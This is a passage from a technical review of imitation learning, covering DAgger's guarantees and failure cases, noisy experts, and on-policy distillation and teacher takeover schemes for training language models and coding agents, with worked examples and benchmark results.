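| DAgger, with the learner's own previous letter | 85.5% |

DAgger's gain was small here, and one version of SEARN did about as well. The learner's past choices had little influence on what it saw next, since they determined only 26 of its 154 input features. In the games, a bad choice could change the whole screen.

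These experiments showed that the problem is real and that corrections can fix it, but the learners were small linear models. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for settings where no-regret algorithms are known, such as linear predictors and kernel methods, though DAgger has often worked well in other settings.

### When no policy fits the corrections

The guarantee depends on ε_N, the error of the best policy in Π on the pooled data. According to Bagnell, either the pooled learning problem becomes too hard to solve with small error, or some round produces a policy that imitates the expert well. The overseer can't use the corrections to predict which will happen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, still lists achievable loss at the visited states among the assumptions behind DAgger's bounds.

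A drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees is an example of a policy class that was too small. According to Bagnell, it flew through dense forest almost as well as the pilot. But its policy reacted only to the current camera image, and the camera had a narrow field of view. The drone would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next. More corrections would have helped little, because the pilot could remember the first tree but the policy had no memory. Bagnell suggested adding memory to the controller.

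ε_N also depends on which policies the learner ran, since they determine the pooled states. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, list this as a drawback of the whole approach when Π doesn't contain the expert, and add that the method doesn't guarantee finding the best policy in Π.

### A learner that keeps changing its mind

Li and Zhang (2022) proved in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that the other term, γ_N, may never go to zero, because a learner that must choose a single policy from Π in each round can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

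Their example has a starting point and two rooms. Going left or right at the start leads to the room on that side, and the learner stays there until the end, whatever it does. The expert goes left at the start, then chooses right in the left room and left in the right room. The opposite choice in either room adds a loss of 1 at each step. Π contains only two policies, "always left" and "always right". With H = 20, the expert has a total loss of 0 and each policy has a total loss of 19.

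For each policy the learner might run, the table shows at how many of the 20 visited states each member of Π would disagree with the expert.

| Policy the learner runs | Disagreements of "always left" | Disagreements of "always right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 19 | 1 |
| Always right | 0 | 20 |

Whichever policy the learner runs, the corrections favour the other one. DAgger would run "always left", learn that "always right" fits the data better, run that, and then switch back. It would keep switching indefinitely, though not in every round. Each row adds up to 20, so in hindsight one of the two policies has at most 10 disagreements per round on average. The learner has at least 19, so its regret is at least 9 disagreements per round, however long it trains. This doesn't contradict the earlier result on Follow-the-Leader, because that result assumed a strongly convex loss, which a choice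 between two separate policies doesn't have.

Choosing at random between the two policies at the start of a run doesn't help, because both lose 19. In ordinary online learning, randomness protects the learner because the opponent must pick the loss before seeing the draw. Here the drawn policy generates the states, so the loss depends on the draw.

Li and Zhang's remedy is to draw a new policy at every step. If the learner picks each policy half of the time, it is wrong half of the time in whichever room it enters, and its loss falls from 19 to 9.5. This works more generally because such a mixture's error on any fixed set of states is the weighted average of its members' errors. The loss is therefore linear in the weights, so standard algorithms achieve average regret that shrinks like 1/√N. Their framework, LOGGER, builds on this fact.

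The remaining loss of 9.5 comes entirely from the limits of Π. On the states that the half-and-half mixture visits, "always left" disagrees with the expert 47.5% of the time, so the bound μHε_N is 1 × 20 × 0.475 = 9.5. No-regret learning cannot reduce this loss further, even though the learner is still far from the expert.

In its plain form, the remedy requires the learner to keep a weight for every policy in Π, which is computationally impossible for a large class. The faster versions in the 2022 paper need a small set of states that includes, for any two policies in Π, a state where they differ. Such sets are known for only a few classes. The 2023 paper instead needs access to sample states that cover everywhere the learner's policies might go. In both papers, the bound on the number of labels needed to bring the estimation error below a given level is about (H/μ)² times smaller than the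 bound for cloning. In the recoverable twenty-step task, that is a factor of 400, ignoring constants.

Li and Zhang also tested a practical variant, Bootstrap-DAgger, which trains several networks on random resamples of the data and averages their actions. They ran it on four simulated robots, both with networks large enough to match the expert and with smaller ones. A group of five networks did better than DAgger in every case but one, where the two were about equal. The improvement came from the data rather than the averaging. On the two robots they examined further, a single network trained on the group's data did as well as the group, while averaging several networks trained on DAgger's data brought no improvement. It therefore matters which of the learner's states the expert sees, as well as how many.

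### Which round's policy to keep

Even when all its conditions hold, the guarantee covers only at least one unidentified policy in the sequence, or one chosen at random. Finding the best one takes further test runs. Many practitioners keep the last policy, reasonably assuming that it has learned from the most data.

Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, showed that this assumption can fail badly in the family of methods that includes DAgger. In their two-step example, a policy is a single number x, used as the action at both steps. The second state is ten times the first action, and the cost is the squared difference between the second action and the second state. The policy x = 0 therefore has zero cost. But a learner that starts at x = 1 reaches state 10, where the expert's action is 10. It moves to x = 10 and reaches state 100, where the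 expert's action is 100. It then moves to 55, the average of the expert's two answers, and next to 220, the average of three. The cost rises from 81 to almost 4 million by the fourth round, even though Π contains a perfect policy. The guarantee still holds because no single number fits the pooled answers, which makes ε_N enormous.

If the second state were half the first action instead of ten times it, the same procedure would converge to zero. Cheng and Boots generalise this into a stability condition, which requires the visited states to respond to a change of policy less strongly than the training loss resists it. When the condition fails, they recommend regularisation, a penalty that makes the learner's updates more cautious. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) shows that under the same condition DAgger's policies come, on average, to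 match the best policy for each round's own states. Li and Zhang prove that without some such condition no efficient algorithm can achieve this in general, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. The last policy is often good enough in practice, according to Bagnell, but an overseer should test it before relying on it.

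## When must the overseer see the learner's own states?

Foster and colleagues proved that a live expert offers no general advantage over cloning with the log loss. In practice, though, language models often learn more from feedback on their own output. The proof assumes that the learner should match the expert who gives the demonstrations, and that Π contains this expert's policy. Work from 2025 and 2026 examines what happens when the expert makes mistakes, when the learner can't represent the expert, and when the expert's values are easier to represent than its actions.

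### Experts that make mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues suppose that the learner can consult only a noisy version of a clean expert. At each step, the noisy expert acts like the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from some noise distribution. They measure regret against the clean expert.

Noise spoils demonstrations because each mistake changes the states that follow. Suppose a task has 31 steps, with no way back after a wrong action, and the choice that separates good policies from bad ones comes at the last step. If η is 20%, the noisy expert reaches that step without a mistake in only about one demonstration in 800, and the other demonstrations contain no information about the choice. A learner that has mastered the first 30 steps reaches it in every run, and the expert's answer there is right four times in five. A majority vote over fifteen answers would usually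 identify the right choice, but collecting fifteen answers from demonstrations would take about 12,000 demonstrations.

For a deterministic clean expert and known noise, the distance D between the learner and the clean expert is at most about

(1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ)/n

With η = 0, this is the log-loss bound for cloning. With η = 0.2 and H = 31, the first factor is 0.8⁻³³, so the learner may need about 1,580 times as many demonstrations as with a clean expert. In the worst case, no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth. The factor becomes large once the expert makes more than about one mistake per sequence.

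| Error rate per step | H = 31 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 2.8 | about 23,600 |
| 20% | about 1,580 | about 8 billion | about 10⁹⁷ |

When the expert comments on the learner's own states, the factor falls to (1 − η)⁻², which is 1.56 for η = 0.2 at any horizon. The expert still gives wrong answers, but they don't affect which state the learner visits next. The factor now multiplies a different distance, the one between the noisy expert's answers and the learner's choices with the same noise added, both taken along the learner's trajectories.

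NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning) reduces this distance much as DAgger reduces its error rate. It keeps a weight for every policy in Π, runs the weighted mixture, and asks the noisy expert for an action at each state. It then raises the weights of the policies that make those actions most likely once the noise is included. To bring the distance from the clean expert down to D, NAIL needs on the order of H² log|Π|/(D²(1 − η)²) runs. In general, the number of runs must grow somewhat with H, but the growth is polynomial.

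If the clean expert is deterministic, a related algorithm works without knowledge of the noise distribution, and its guarantee doesn't depend on H. The algorithm requires η(1 + ρ) < 1, where ρ is the highest probability that the noise assigns to any single action. The correct action appears at least 1 − η of the time and any one wrong action at most ηρ of the time, so this condition ensures that the correct action is the most common. If an overseer makes the same mistake more often than not, asking again won't reveal what the clean expert would have done.

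### Tests with noisy teachers

In Sriraman and colleagues' addition test, small networks output the running total, modulo 7, after each of 31 numbers. The expert network was almost perfect, but the researchers replaced each of its digits with a random one 20% of the time. They also made all of the expert's answers after the first error random, which is harsher than independent mistakes at each step. Only about 3 in 1,000 demonstrations had no errors.

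After more than a million expert sequences, neither fine-tuning nor two standard forms of on-policy distillation had learned anything. Two versions based on the new theory reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that the standard forms sampled the student's tokens at random, whereas the new versions always took the student's most probable token. Sampling sometimes causes a mistake, and in this test a mistake made every later answer from the expert useless. On-policy feedback was therefore not enough, because the student also had to avoid errors caused only by sampling. A little randomness in the student's choices was harmless, and only a lot of it caused problems.

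With a clean expert, fine-tuning learned fastest. At some intermediate lengths and noise levels, slightly noisy demonstrations worked better than clean ones. The researchers point to earlier work in which noise helped cloning by exposing the learner to states off the expert's usual path.

In the second test, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 270 million to solve GSM-8K problems. To create noise, the researchers sampled the teacher at temperature 4, which flattens its probabilities so much that it often writes gibberish. The teacher's accuracy fell from about 60% to 0%. Students trained by fine-tuning or standard distillation also scored 0%. Students that chose their most probable tokens improved on their starting accuracy of 9%, although the paper's main text reports success for only one of the two versions and the appendix reports it for both.

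A teacher that produces no correct answers can still help, because raising the temperature doesn't change how it ranks tokens. At any one state in a sensible piece of text, its most likely token stays the same, even though a long series of samples will almost certainly go wrong.

On GSM-8K at the ordinary temperature of 1, all the on-policy methods did much better than fine-tuning, and the best reached about 40%. Cloning therefore did as well as on-policy feedback only on the addition task. Noise is unlikely to explain the GSM-8K result at temperature 1, and the researchers suggest that the student was too small to represent its teacher.

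### How the log loss amplifies a poor fit

Rohatgi and colleagues study cloning when the expert is outside Π. If the best policy in Π is a distance D* from the expert, the policy that minimises the log loss can be about H × D* away, even with unlimited demonstrations.

For example, suppose the expert is deterministic and Π contains two policies. Policy A copies the expert exactly except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives the expert's token a probability of 10% at every step. Policy B gives the expert's token a probability of 99.8% at every step on every prompt. The average log loss per step is 0.001 × ln 10 ≈ 0.0023 for A and −ln 0.998 ≈ 0.0020 for B, so with enough data cloning picks B. But A departs from the expert in only 0.1% of runs, while B departs in 4% of runs with 20 steps and 86% of runs with 1,000 steps. The log loss penalizes A for every token in its few bad runs, whereas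 the departure rate counts each of those runs only once.

If A gave an expert token a probability of zero, its loss on that demonstration would be infinite, and cloning would reject A however good it was elsewhere. A teacher model can prevent this by supplying its action probabilities along with its demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues mix a tiny share of these probabilities into the learner's during training, which limits the penalty but doesn't remove the growth with H.

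The demonstrations do contain enough information to choose A. Rohatgi and colleagues use the ρ-estimator, a method from statistics that compares two policies on whole trajectories and limits each demonstration's influence by scoring it between −1 and 1. With 1,000 steps, A gains about 0.46 on each ordinary demonstration and loses about 1 on each rare one, so the method chooses A by a wide margin. In general, the method finds a policy whose distance from the expert is at most a constant multiple of D*, plus an error that shrinks with more data.

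But the method must search for a policy that does well against every rival in Π, which is impractical for large networks. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm that uses only demonstrations can keep the error factor from growing with the horizon H, even for simple linear models. Slower growth may be possible. With only two tokens to choose from, learning in blocks of K tokens reduces the factor to about H/K, but the computation needed rises steeply with K.

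The factor of H can remain even when the expert corrects the learner. It applies to Forward Training and to any other method that chooses the policy for each step without using what the expert does later. However, the proof relies on an expert that Π can match almost perfectly, with a D* of 2⁻ᴴ. For 20 steps, 20 times that amount is only about 0.00002. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor.

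### A gap that doesn't depend on length

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that error accumulation isn't the main reason on-policy feedback has an advantage. They treat a complete answer as a single action (H = 1), so there are no later steps for errors to affect.

In the example behind their proof, each prompt has three possible answers. The expert nearly always gives a correct answer that the student cannot produce. The student can choose only between the other two. One of these is also correct, and the expert gives it once in C attempts. With n demonstrations and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the student's regret is at least on the order of C log|Π|/n, up to a maximum set by the reward.

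Suppose there are ten equally common prompts and C is 1,000. Each prompt's useful answer appears in one demonstration in 10,000. After 10,000 demonstrations, the student still hasn't seen it for about 37% of the prompts, so it has to guess and gets about 18% of its answers wrong. If the student could propose an answer and learn what probability the expert gives that answer, ten questions would be enough, because the wrong answer always has a probability of zero.

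The student benefits in this example from the kind of feedback it receives, which is the expert's evaluation of an answer that the student is able to give. With H = 1, the only state is the prompt, which is the same for the expert and the student, so asking the expert to answer it again would only produce another demonstration. The result therefore supports on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities, more directly than it supports DAgger, which asks only for actions.

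Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when the student can represent the expert. They created the expert by training a model with reinforcement learning, then trained a copy of the starting model to imitate it. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and two sets of math problems, GSM-8K and DeepScaleR. On all three, fine-tuning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation improved neither accuracy nor training speed.

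Fine-tuning did much worse with experts that the student probably couldn't represent. When the expert was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the student's accuracy on GSM-8K fell well short of the expert's, which was over 95%. The student also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with at most 0.5 points when it learned from the expert it could represent.

In these experiments, an expert trained from the student's own starting point is probably close to it as well as representable, so representability may not be the only reason the expert is easier to learn from. The experiments also don't test on-policy distillation from the experts that were out of reach, so they show that fine-tuning struggles with those experts but not that on-policy feedback solves the problem. The GSM-8K result from Sriraman and colleagues at temperature 1 provides part of this missing comparison.

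### When imitation improves reward

When a student can't match its expert, some of the differences between them matter more than others. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. On AIME mathematics competition problems, the share of answers containing the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy differed by only about 5. They conclude that the distance Rohatgi and colleagues use can be far too pessimistic, because most rewards don't depend on everything that distinguishes two policies.

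Their alternative looks at how the expert's signal relates to reward. The student tries to maximise the average of f, a score based on the probability that the expert gives to the student's answer. On-policy distillation uses the logarithm of this probability, together with a term that keeps the student's answers varied. For an answer y to a prompt x, the score can take the form

f = α r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x)

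where r is the reward, α is a positive number measuring how strongly the score follows reward, h contains the expert's other preferences, such as a liking for short answers, and b depends only on the prompt. Any score fits this form for a suitable h, so the substance of the condition lies in what it requires of h. Among the student policies with scores close to the best available, none may owe much of its score to h.

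To prove the guarantee, let π* be a good policy in Π. Suppose π's average score is within u of the best and its average h is at most w higher than that of π*. Subtracting the two policies' average scores cancels b and leaves α(J(π*) − J(π)) ≤ u + w. Therefore π loses at most (u + w)/α in reward relative to π*.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with points on a plane. A policy scatters points (x, y) around a centre, and a point earns 1 if y is at least 0. The expert's centre is (−2, 2). If a student must keep its centre at x = 0, imitation moves the centre to (0, 2), where the student earns 0.977 on average. This student misses only the expert's x, which has no effect on reward. If a second student must keep the x and y of its centre equal, imitation moves the centre to (0, 0), where the student earns only 0.5. It could have earned 0.977 at (2, 2), but that centre is further from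 the expert's. Imitation lowers the second student's reward because it reduces y to bring x closer to the expert's.

They then distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised its average accuracy on AIME from 25.0% to 32.8%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it to only 27.1%. The researchers estimated (u + w)/α from 162 saved versions of the student, and the estimate was lower for the Skywork teacher throughout. That agrees with the theory, but two teachers are a small sample. The estimate also requires rewards for the student's answers, so an overseer without a reliable reward can't use it to choose a teacher.

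### Experts whose values are simpler than their actions

Some of an expert's choices have no effect on reward. A writer may pick "big" or "large" by ear, and a driver may pass an obstacle on either side. A policy that reproduces these choices can be much more complicated than a function that gives each action's value, because equally good actions have equal values. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which the observations contain irrelevant noise. Any policy class that contains the expert for every task must be exponentially large, but a single two-dimensional class of value functions covers all the tasks.

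They therefore assume only that the learner has a class 𝒬 of candidate value functions that contains Qᵉ, the expert's value function from the performance difference lemma. The expert gives actions at the learner's states, as in DAgger, but never reveals a value or a reward, whereas the expert in AggreVaTe supplies the values.

The lemma would give the learner's regret if Qᵉ were known. Since it isn't, the algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), looks for a policy whose regret by that formula would be small under every function in 𝒬. Qᵉ is one of them, so the true regret must also be small. OVI does the following for each step h of the task, starting with the first:

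1. Run the policy learned so far up to step h, and ask the expert for its action at each state reached there.
2. Start with a policy for step h that chooses every action equally often.
3. Find the function in 𝒬 that gives the expert's actions the largest lead over the current policy's actions.
4. Raise the probabilities of the actions that this function values highly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

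Like Forward Training, OVI finishes learning one step of the task before it moves to the next, so the states at step h stay the same while it learns how to act in them.

To reach a regret of Δ, OVI needs on the order of

H⁵R⁴ log(A) log|𝒬| / Δ⁴

expert queries, where A is the number of actions and the formula leaves out smaller logarithmic terms. The size of Π doesn't appear. But halving Δ takes 16 times as many queries, and doubling H takes 32 times as many even if R stays the same. A variant that reuses the expert's answers needs only about H³R² log|𝒬|/Δ² queries, although the learner still has to make many more runs than that.

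### Why demonstrations can't replace these queries

Suppose an expert can go left or right at the first step and always goes left. In the left room, every action earns 1. In the right room, one of two buttons earns 1 and the other nothing. The expert knows which button to press, so both directions have the same value. 𝒬 contains two functions, which differ only in which button has the higher value.

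Demonstrations never show the right room, so the learner can't tell from them which button is correct there. A learner that chooses actions only by their values goes left and right equally often, and has to guess when it reaches the right room. It loses 1/4 on average, however many demonstrations it has, but asking the expert a single question in the right room would remove the loss. Viano and colleagues prove a lower bound of 1/4 for a broad family of methods that derive a policy from value functions.

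A clone would do well here by always going left. But suppose there are many starting points, and the expert's harmless preference varies among them without any pattern. A clone then has to see each starting point before it can copy the expert's choice there. Viano and colleagues prove that with X states, two steps and only two functions in 𝒬, any method that uses only demonstrations can need on the order of X/Δ demonstrations. One exception is when the expert is optimal and its demonstrations already cover the relevant states well, but the researchers don't consider this condition easy to meet.

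Even a learner that knows the reward function exactly and can query the expert still needs on the order of X/Δ rounds for some two-step tasks. The reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them, whereas Qᵉ identifies both.

To test OVI, Viano and colleagues trained experts on four simulated control tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners' layers ranged from 64 units down to 2. The demonstration-based methods received ten expert trajectories, and the interactive methods received ten rounds of expert answers along their own trajectories. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did better than both at every size and still performed well with 2 units per layer. SPOIL, a value-based method that uses only demonstrations, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. These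 tests used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, so they support the general approach more than the exact algorithm in the theorem.

In a separate artificial task, OVI's regret fell faster than DAgger's, but only DAgger's trajectories became more like the expert's. To achieve this, DAgger had to learn many choices that had no effect on reward.

### How far the explanations agree

Everyone in this debate agrees that demonstrations can be enough when the expert is clean and Π contains its policy, but they disagree about which condition usually fails. Sriraman and colleagues developed their noise model partly because on-policy distillation reportedly beats fine-tuning even when the teacher and student have the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues tested such pairs and found no advantage. The findings may differ because Zhang and colleagues' teachers were accurate enough when sampled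 that mistakes spoiled few demonstrations, but neither paper tests this directly.

Zhang and colleagues have good evidence against error accumulation as a general explanation. Their DeepScaleR answers could run to thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning still matched the expert. But the test used an expert that the student could represent and judged the student against that same expert. It therefore doesn't cover a noisy expert or a student that can't fit its expert, which are the cases where length matters in the other papers. The H = 1 example shows that a gap can exist without a long horizon, but a long horizon may still widen it.

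### Human overseers

The experiments all use trained models as experts, so their relevance to people depends on which of the assumptions hold for people. People make slips in long tasks, and at an error rate of 1% the worst case for demonstrations is already severe at 1,000 steps. But a person can reread a demonstration and correct it before handing it over, which the noise model doesn't allow for. People's mistakes can also be systematic. Someone who consistently misjudges one kind of case will give the same wrong answer at the learner's states as in a demonstration.

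Many human experts are probably outside Π, since they draw on perception and experience that the model lacks. But the feedback that Zhang and colleagues analyse is hard for people to give, because a person can't calculate the probability that they would have written a particular answer, as a teacher model can. People can say how good the answer is, which is a different kind of feedback.

OVI needs only the expert's next action, which people can supply, and it suits experts who have many equally good ways to phrase something. Its drawback is the number of questions its worst-case guarantee requires. For an 80-turn coding session with R = 1 and a target regret of 0.1, H³R²/Δ² is about 51 million, before the factor for the size of 𝒬. The control tasks needed only ten rounds of answers, but Viano and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

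## What happens when a stronger model corrects a language model's own outputs?

Unlike a human overseer, a teacher model can give a probability for every token its student writes, cheaply enough to comment on every attempt.

### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token in that position. If the student's probability for a token a in state s is π(a | s) and the teacher's is e(a | s), the penalty for the token is

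log π(a | s) − log e(a | s)

The penalty is positive when the teacher finds the token less likely than the student did, and training then makes the token rarer. When the penalty is negative, training makes the token more common. The total penalty for an answer, averaged over the answers the student writes, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖e) = 𝔼[ Σₕ log π(aₕ | sₕ) − log e(aₕ | sₕ) ]

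As in the performance difference lemma, the average is over the learner's own trajectories. But each term measures disagreement with the teacher rather than lost reward, so even harmless differences in wording count.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text lowers the forward divergence, KL(e‖π), which averages over the teacher's trajectories and penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote. The reverse divergence instead penalises the student for writing something the teacher would not. The two have the same minimum if the student can copy the teacher exactly, but minimising them can lead to very different behaviour if it can't.

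### A two-token example

Suppose the prompt asks for a large city in California and every answer has two tokens. The teacher starts with "San" or "Los" equally often. It follows "San" with "Francisco" and "Los" with "Angeles" 99% of the time, and swaps the endings the other 1%. The student's second token can't depend on its first. Its only parameter, p, is both its probability of starting with "San" and its probability of ending with "Francisco".

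Fine-tuning gives p = 0.5, because half of the teacher's answers start with "San" and half end with "Francisco". The student then writes "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half of the time. Minimising the reverse divergence gives p ≈ 0.99 or, by symmetry, p ≈ 0.01. The student then almost always names the same city, but it combines parts of the two names in only about 2% of its answers.

The penalties also show where an answer went wrong. If the student has p = 0.5 and writes "Los Francisco", the penalty for "Los" is zero, because the teacher gives it the same probability. The penalty for "Francisco" is ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 3.9.

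Thinking Machines Lab simplifies the calculation by updating each token according to its own penalty and ignoring its effect on later penalties. In the example, this stops at p ≈ 0.8 and leaves about a third of the answers mixed up, because the first token's update ignores that a more predictable start would make the second token safer. The lab accepts that including later penalties is mathematically more correct, but found that it didn't improve results in practice.

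A penalty on one token doesn't show what the student should have written instead. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that lowering a token's probability mostly benefits alternatives to which the student already gives high probability. A token that the teacher prefers but the student almost never writes gains very little. On-policy distillation therefore usually follows fine-tuning on teacher text, which can teach the student tokens it would never have produced.

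### Origins and costs

Song and Zheng trace the method to two papers from 2023. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, lets the developer choose what share of the training answers the student writes and which divergence to minimise. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimises the reverse divergence over whole sequences, so its updates account for how a token affects the text after it.

On-policy distillation became much more widely known in 2025, mainly because it needs little compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to improve a small model that had already trained on teacher text and scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was smaller, with reinforcement learning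 at 61.3% and on-policy distillation at 63.3%. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same recipe for models that also process images, training the student first on teacher text and then on its own text.

Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the approach with an 8-billion-parameter student. Fine-tuning on teacher answers to 400,000 prompts brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then brought it to 70%. By extrapolating the fine-tuning curve, the lab estimated that further fine-tuning would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, though nobody ran that experiment. On that estimate, distillation needed 9 times less computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to generate them.

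Distillation takes less compute partly because the teacher gives more feedback, scoring every token in a single pass through the text, whereas a final score gives one number for the whole answer. But none of these compute figures include training the teacher. Qwen's largest models went through four stages of training that included reinforcement learning, so distillation passed on the results of that process with less compute but did not replace it.

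### Teacher and student take turns

The results so far concern plain-text answers, but Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tested corrections on coding agents with up to 100 turns to fix a bug. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family.

As in DAgger, either the student or the teacher is picked at random to act at each turn, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's action in both cases. The feedback is ordinary text, so the method also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

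Training had five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the other three. At 60%, fewer than one run in 100 would go ten turns without a student action, so the student influenced nearly all the later states. But DAgger's guarantee requires the teacher's average share to go to zero, and here the share never fell below 60%. DAgger also retrains on the data from all rounds, while this student trained on each new batch separately. The researchers also discarded runs that ended without a patch, which removed some of the positions where the student was most stuck.

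The study compared several methods on 100 held-out tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks, and on 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Training method | 4B, held-out | 4B, Verified | 8B, held-out | 8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
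| Fine-tuning on teacher runs | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| Mixing turn by turn | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

Mixing turns outperformed on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger. Those gaps are 18 and 17 tasks, and each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. Neither gap would be convincing alone, but the methods rank in the same order at both sizes.

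The low scores for reinforcement learning are weaker evidence because the other methods drew on 2,338 training tasks, while reinforcement learning used a subset of 293 that earlier researchers had selected for moderate difficulty. The comparison doesn't show how well final judgments would work with the same range of tasks.

Mixing helped most early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student trained with mixing solved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the weak student's early runs, which often failed before they reached a useful position. With more data, the mixed method reached 26%, while fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

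Fine-tuning reduced the divergence between student and teacher on the student's own runs from 0.27 to 0.10 per token, but the divergence then rose to about 0.126. With mixing, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this if fine-tuning improves the student on the teacher's states but makes it somewhat worse on its own.

Li and colleagues analyzed the failures and conclude that the main remaining limit is how much text the model can handle. Of the mixed method's runs that ended without a patch, 57.5% had overflowed the 4B student's context. But only about ten runs ended without a patch. In 71% of all tasks, the student submitted a patch that didn't solve the problem, so choosing the right fix seems a much bigger difficulty.

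### The teacher takes over

Lauffer and colleagues used a simpler scheme. The student works alone until a randomly chosen turn, up to turn 30, and the teacher then finishes the task. Training uses only the teacher's turns from runs whose patches pass the tests.

The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training on another 3,000 complete demonstrations from the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised this to 36.0%, while a mixture of 961 takeover runs and 961 demonstrations raised it to 39.0%. Increasing the demonstrations in the mixture to 2,000 gave 40.0%. For a 7-billion-parameter student, takeover runs raised the score on the related SWE-bench Lite from 13.3% to 17%.

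The student's own turns were useful as context but not as examples to copy. Training the larger student on those turns as well lowered its score to 31.8%, erasing nearly all the gain, while the smaller student's score didn't change. Some repetitive runs were harmful to train on even though their patches passed. Removing runs with the same action three times in a row, or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row, raised the larger student's score by 3.6 points and the smaller student's by 6.

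DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover this scheme because it requires the expert's answers at the states the learner visits, and after a takeover the expert's actions determine which states come next. In the recoverable twenty-step task, the expert gets back on track with its first action, so each takeover supplies at most one off-track correction. For the clone that slips 1% of the time, a takeover at a random step happens off track in about 9 of 100 runs, while DAgger would collect corrections at all 179 off-track states in the same 100 runs.

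The student also changes as it trains, so the positions where the teacher took over become less typical of the student's behaviour. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new runs as training proceeds. The scheme loses the guarantee, but it produces finished patches that can be tested. DAgger asks the expert for only one action at a time, so it doesn't show whether the expert's plan would have worked.

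### What the teacher must reveal

A teacher model can provide its probabilities for every possible next token or only for the token that appears in the text. Thinking Machines Lab used the second option. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) works out how much the difference matters, both when the student writes the training text and when the teacher does.

They look for guarantees of the form

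KL(π̂‖e) ≤ C₁ × min KL(π‖e) + C₂ × log(|Π|/δ)/n

where π̂ is the trained student and the minimum is over all policies in Π. C₁ measures how much the method amplifies a poor fit, and C₂ how much data it needs. They assume that no policy in Π is more than eᴮ times as likely as the teacher to produce any trajectory. B can grow with the length of the text, so the guarantee isn't necessarily independent of the horizon.

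With full distributions, the best possible C₁ and C₂ are both of order B, whether the teacher or the student writes the text. If the teacher writes it, the probabilities of the tokens it wrote are enough for the same result. If the student writes it and sees only the probabilities of its own tokens, C₂ can be larger by a factor of about m/log m, where m is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of policies in Π, and eᴮ.

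For example, suppose the teacher gives half of its probability to one of 1,000 tokens and divides the rest evenly among the others. The full distribution identifies that token. A few samples from the teacher also reveal it, because about half of them will be that token. But a student that can only query one token at a time needs about 500 queries on average to find it.

The setting was different in Zhang and colleagues' example, where ten probability queries did better than thousands of demonstrations. That student had only two possible answers to ask about, and the teacher gave the bad one a probability of zero, which Liu and colleagues' assumption rules out. Asking about the student's own choices is therefore efficient when the student has few plausible choices, but not when the teacher might prefer almost any answer.

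The theory also doesn't imply that ordinary fine-tuning is as good as on-policy distillation. Its guarantee for training on teacher-written text without the teacher's full distributions relies on the ρ-estimator, which is impractical for large networks.

### How a common objective can keep the worse student

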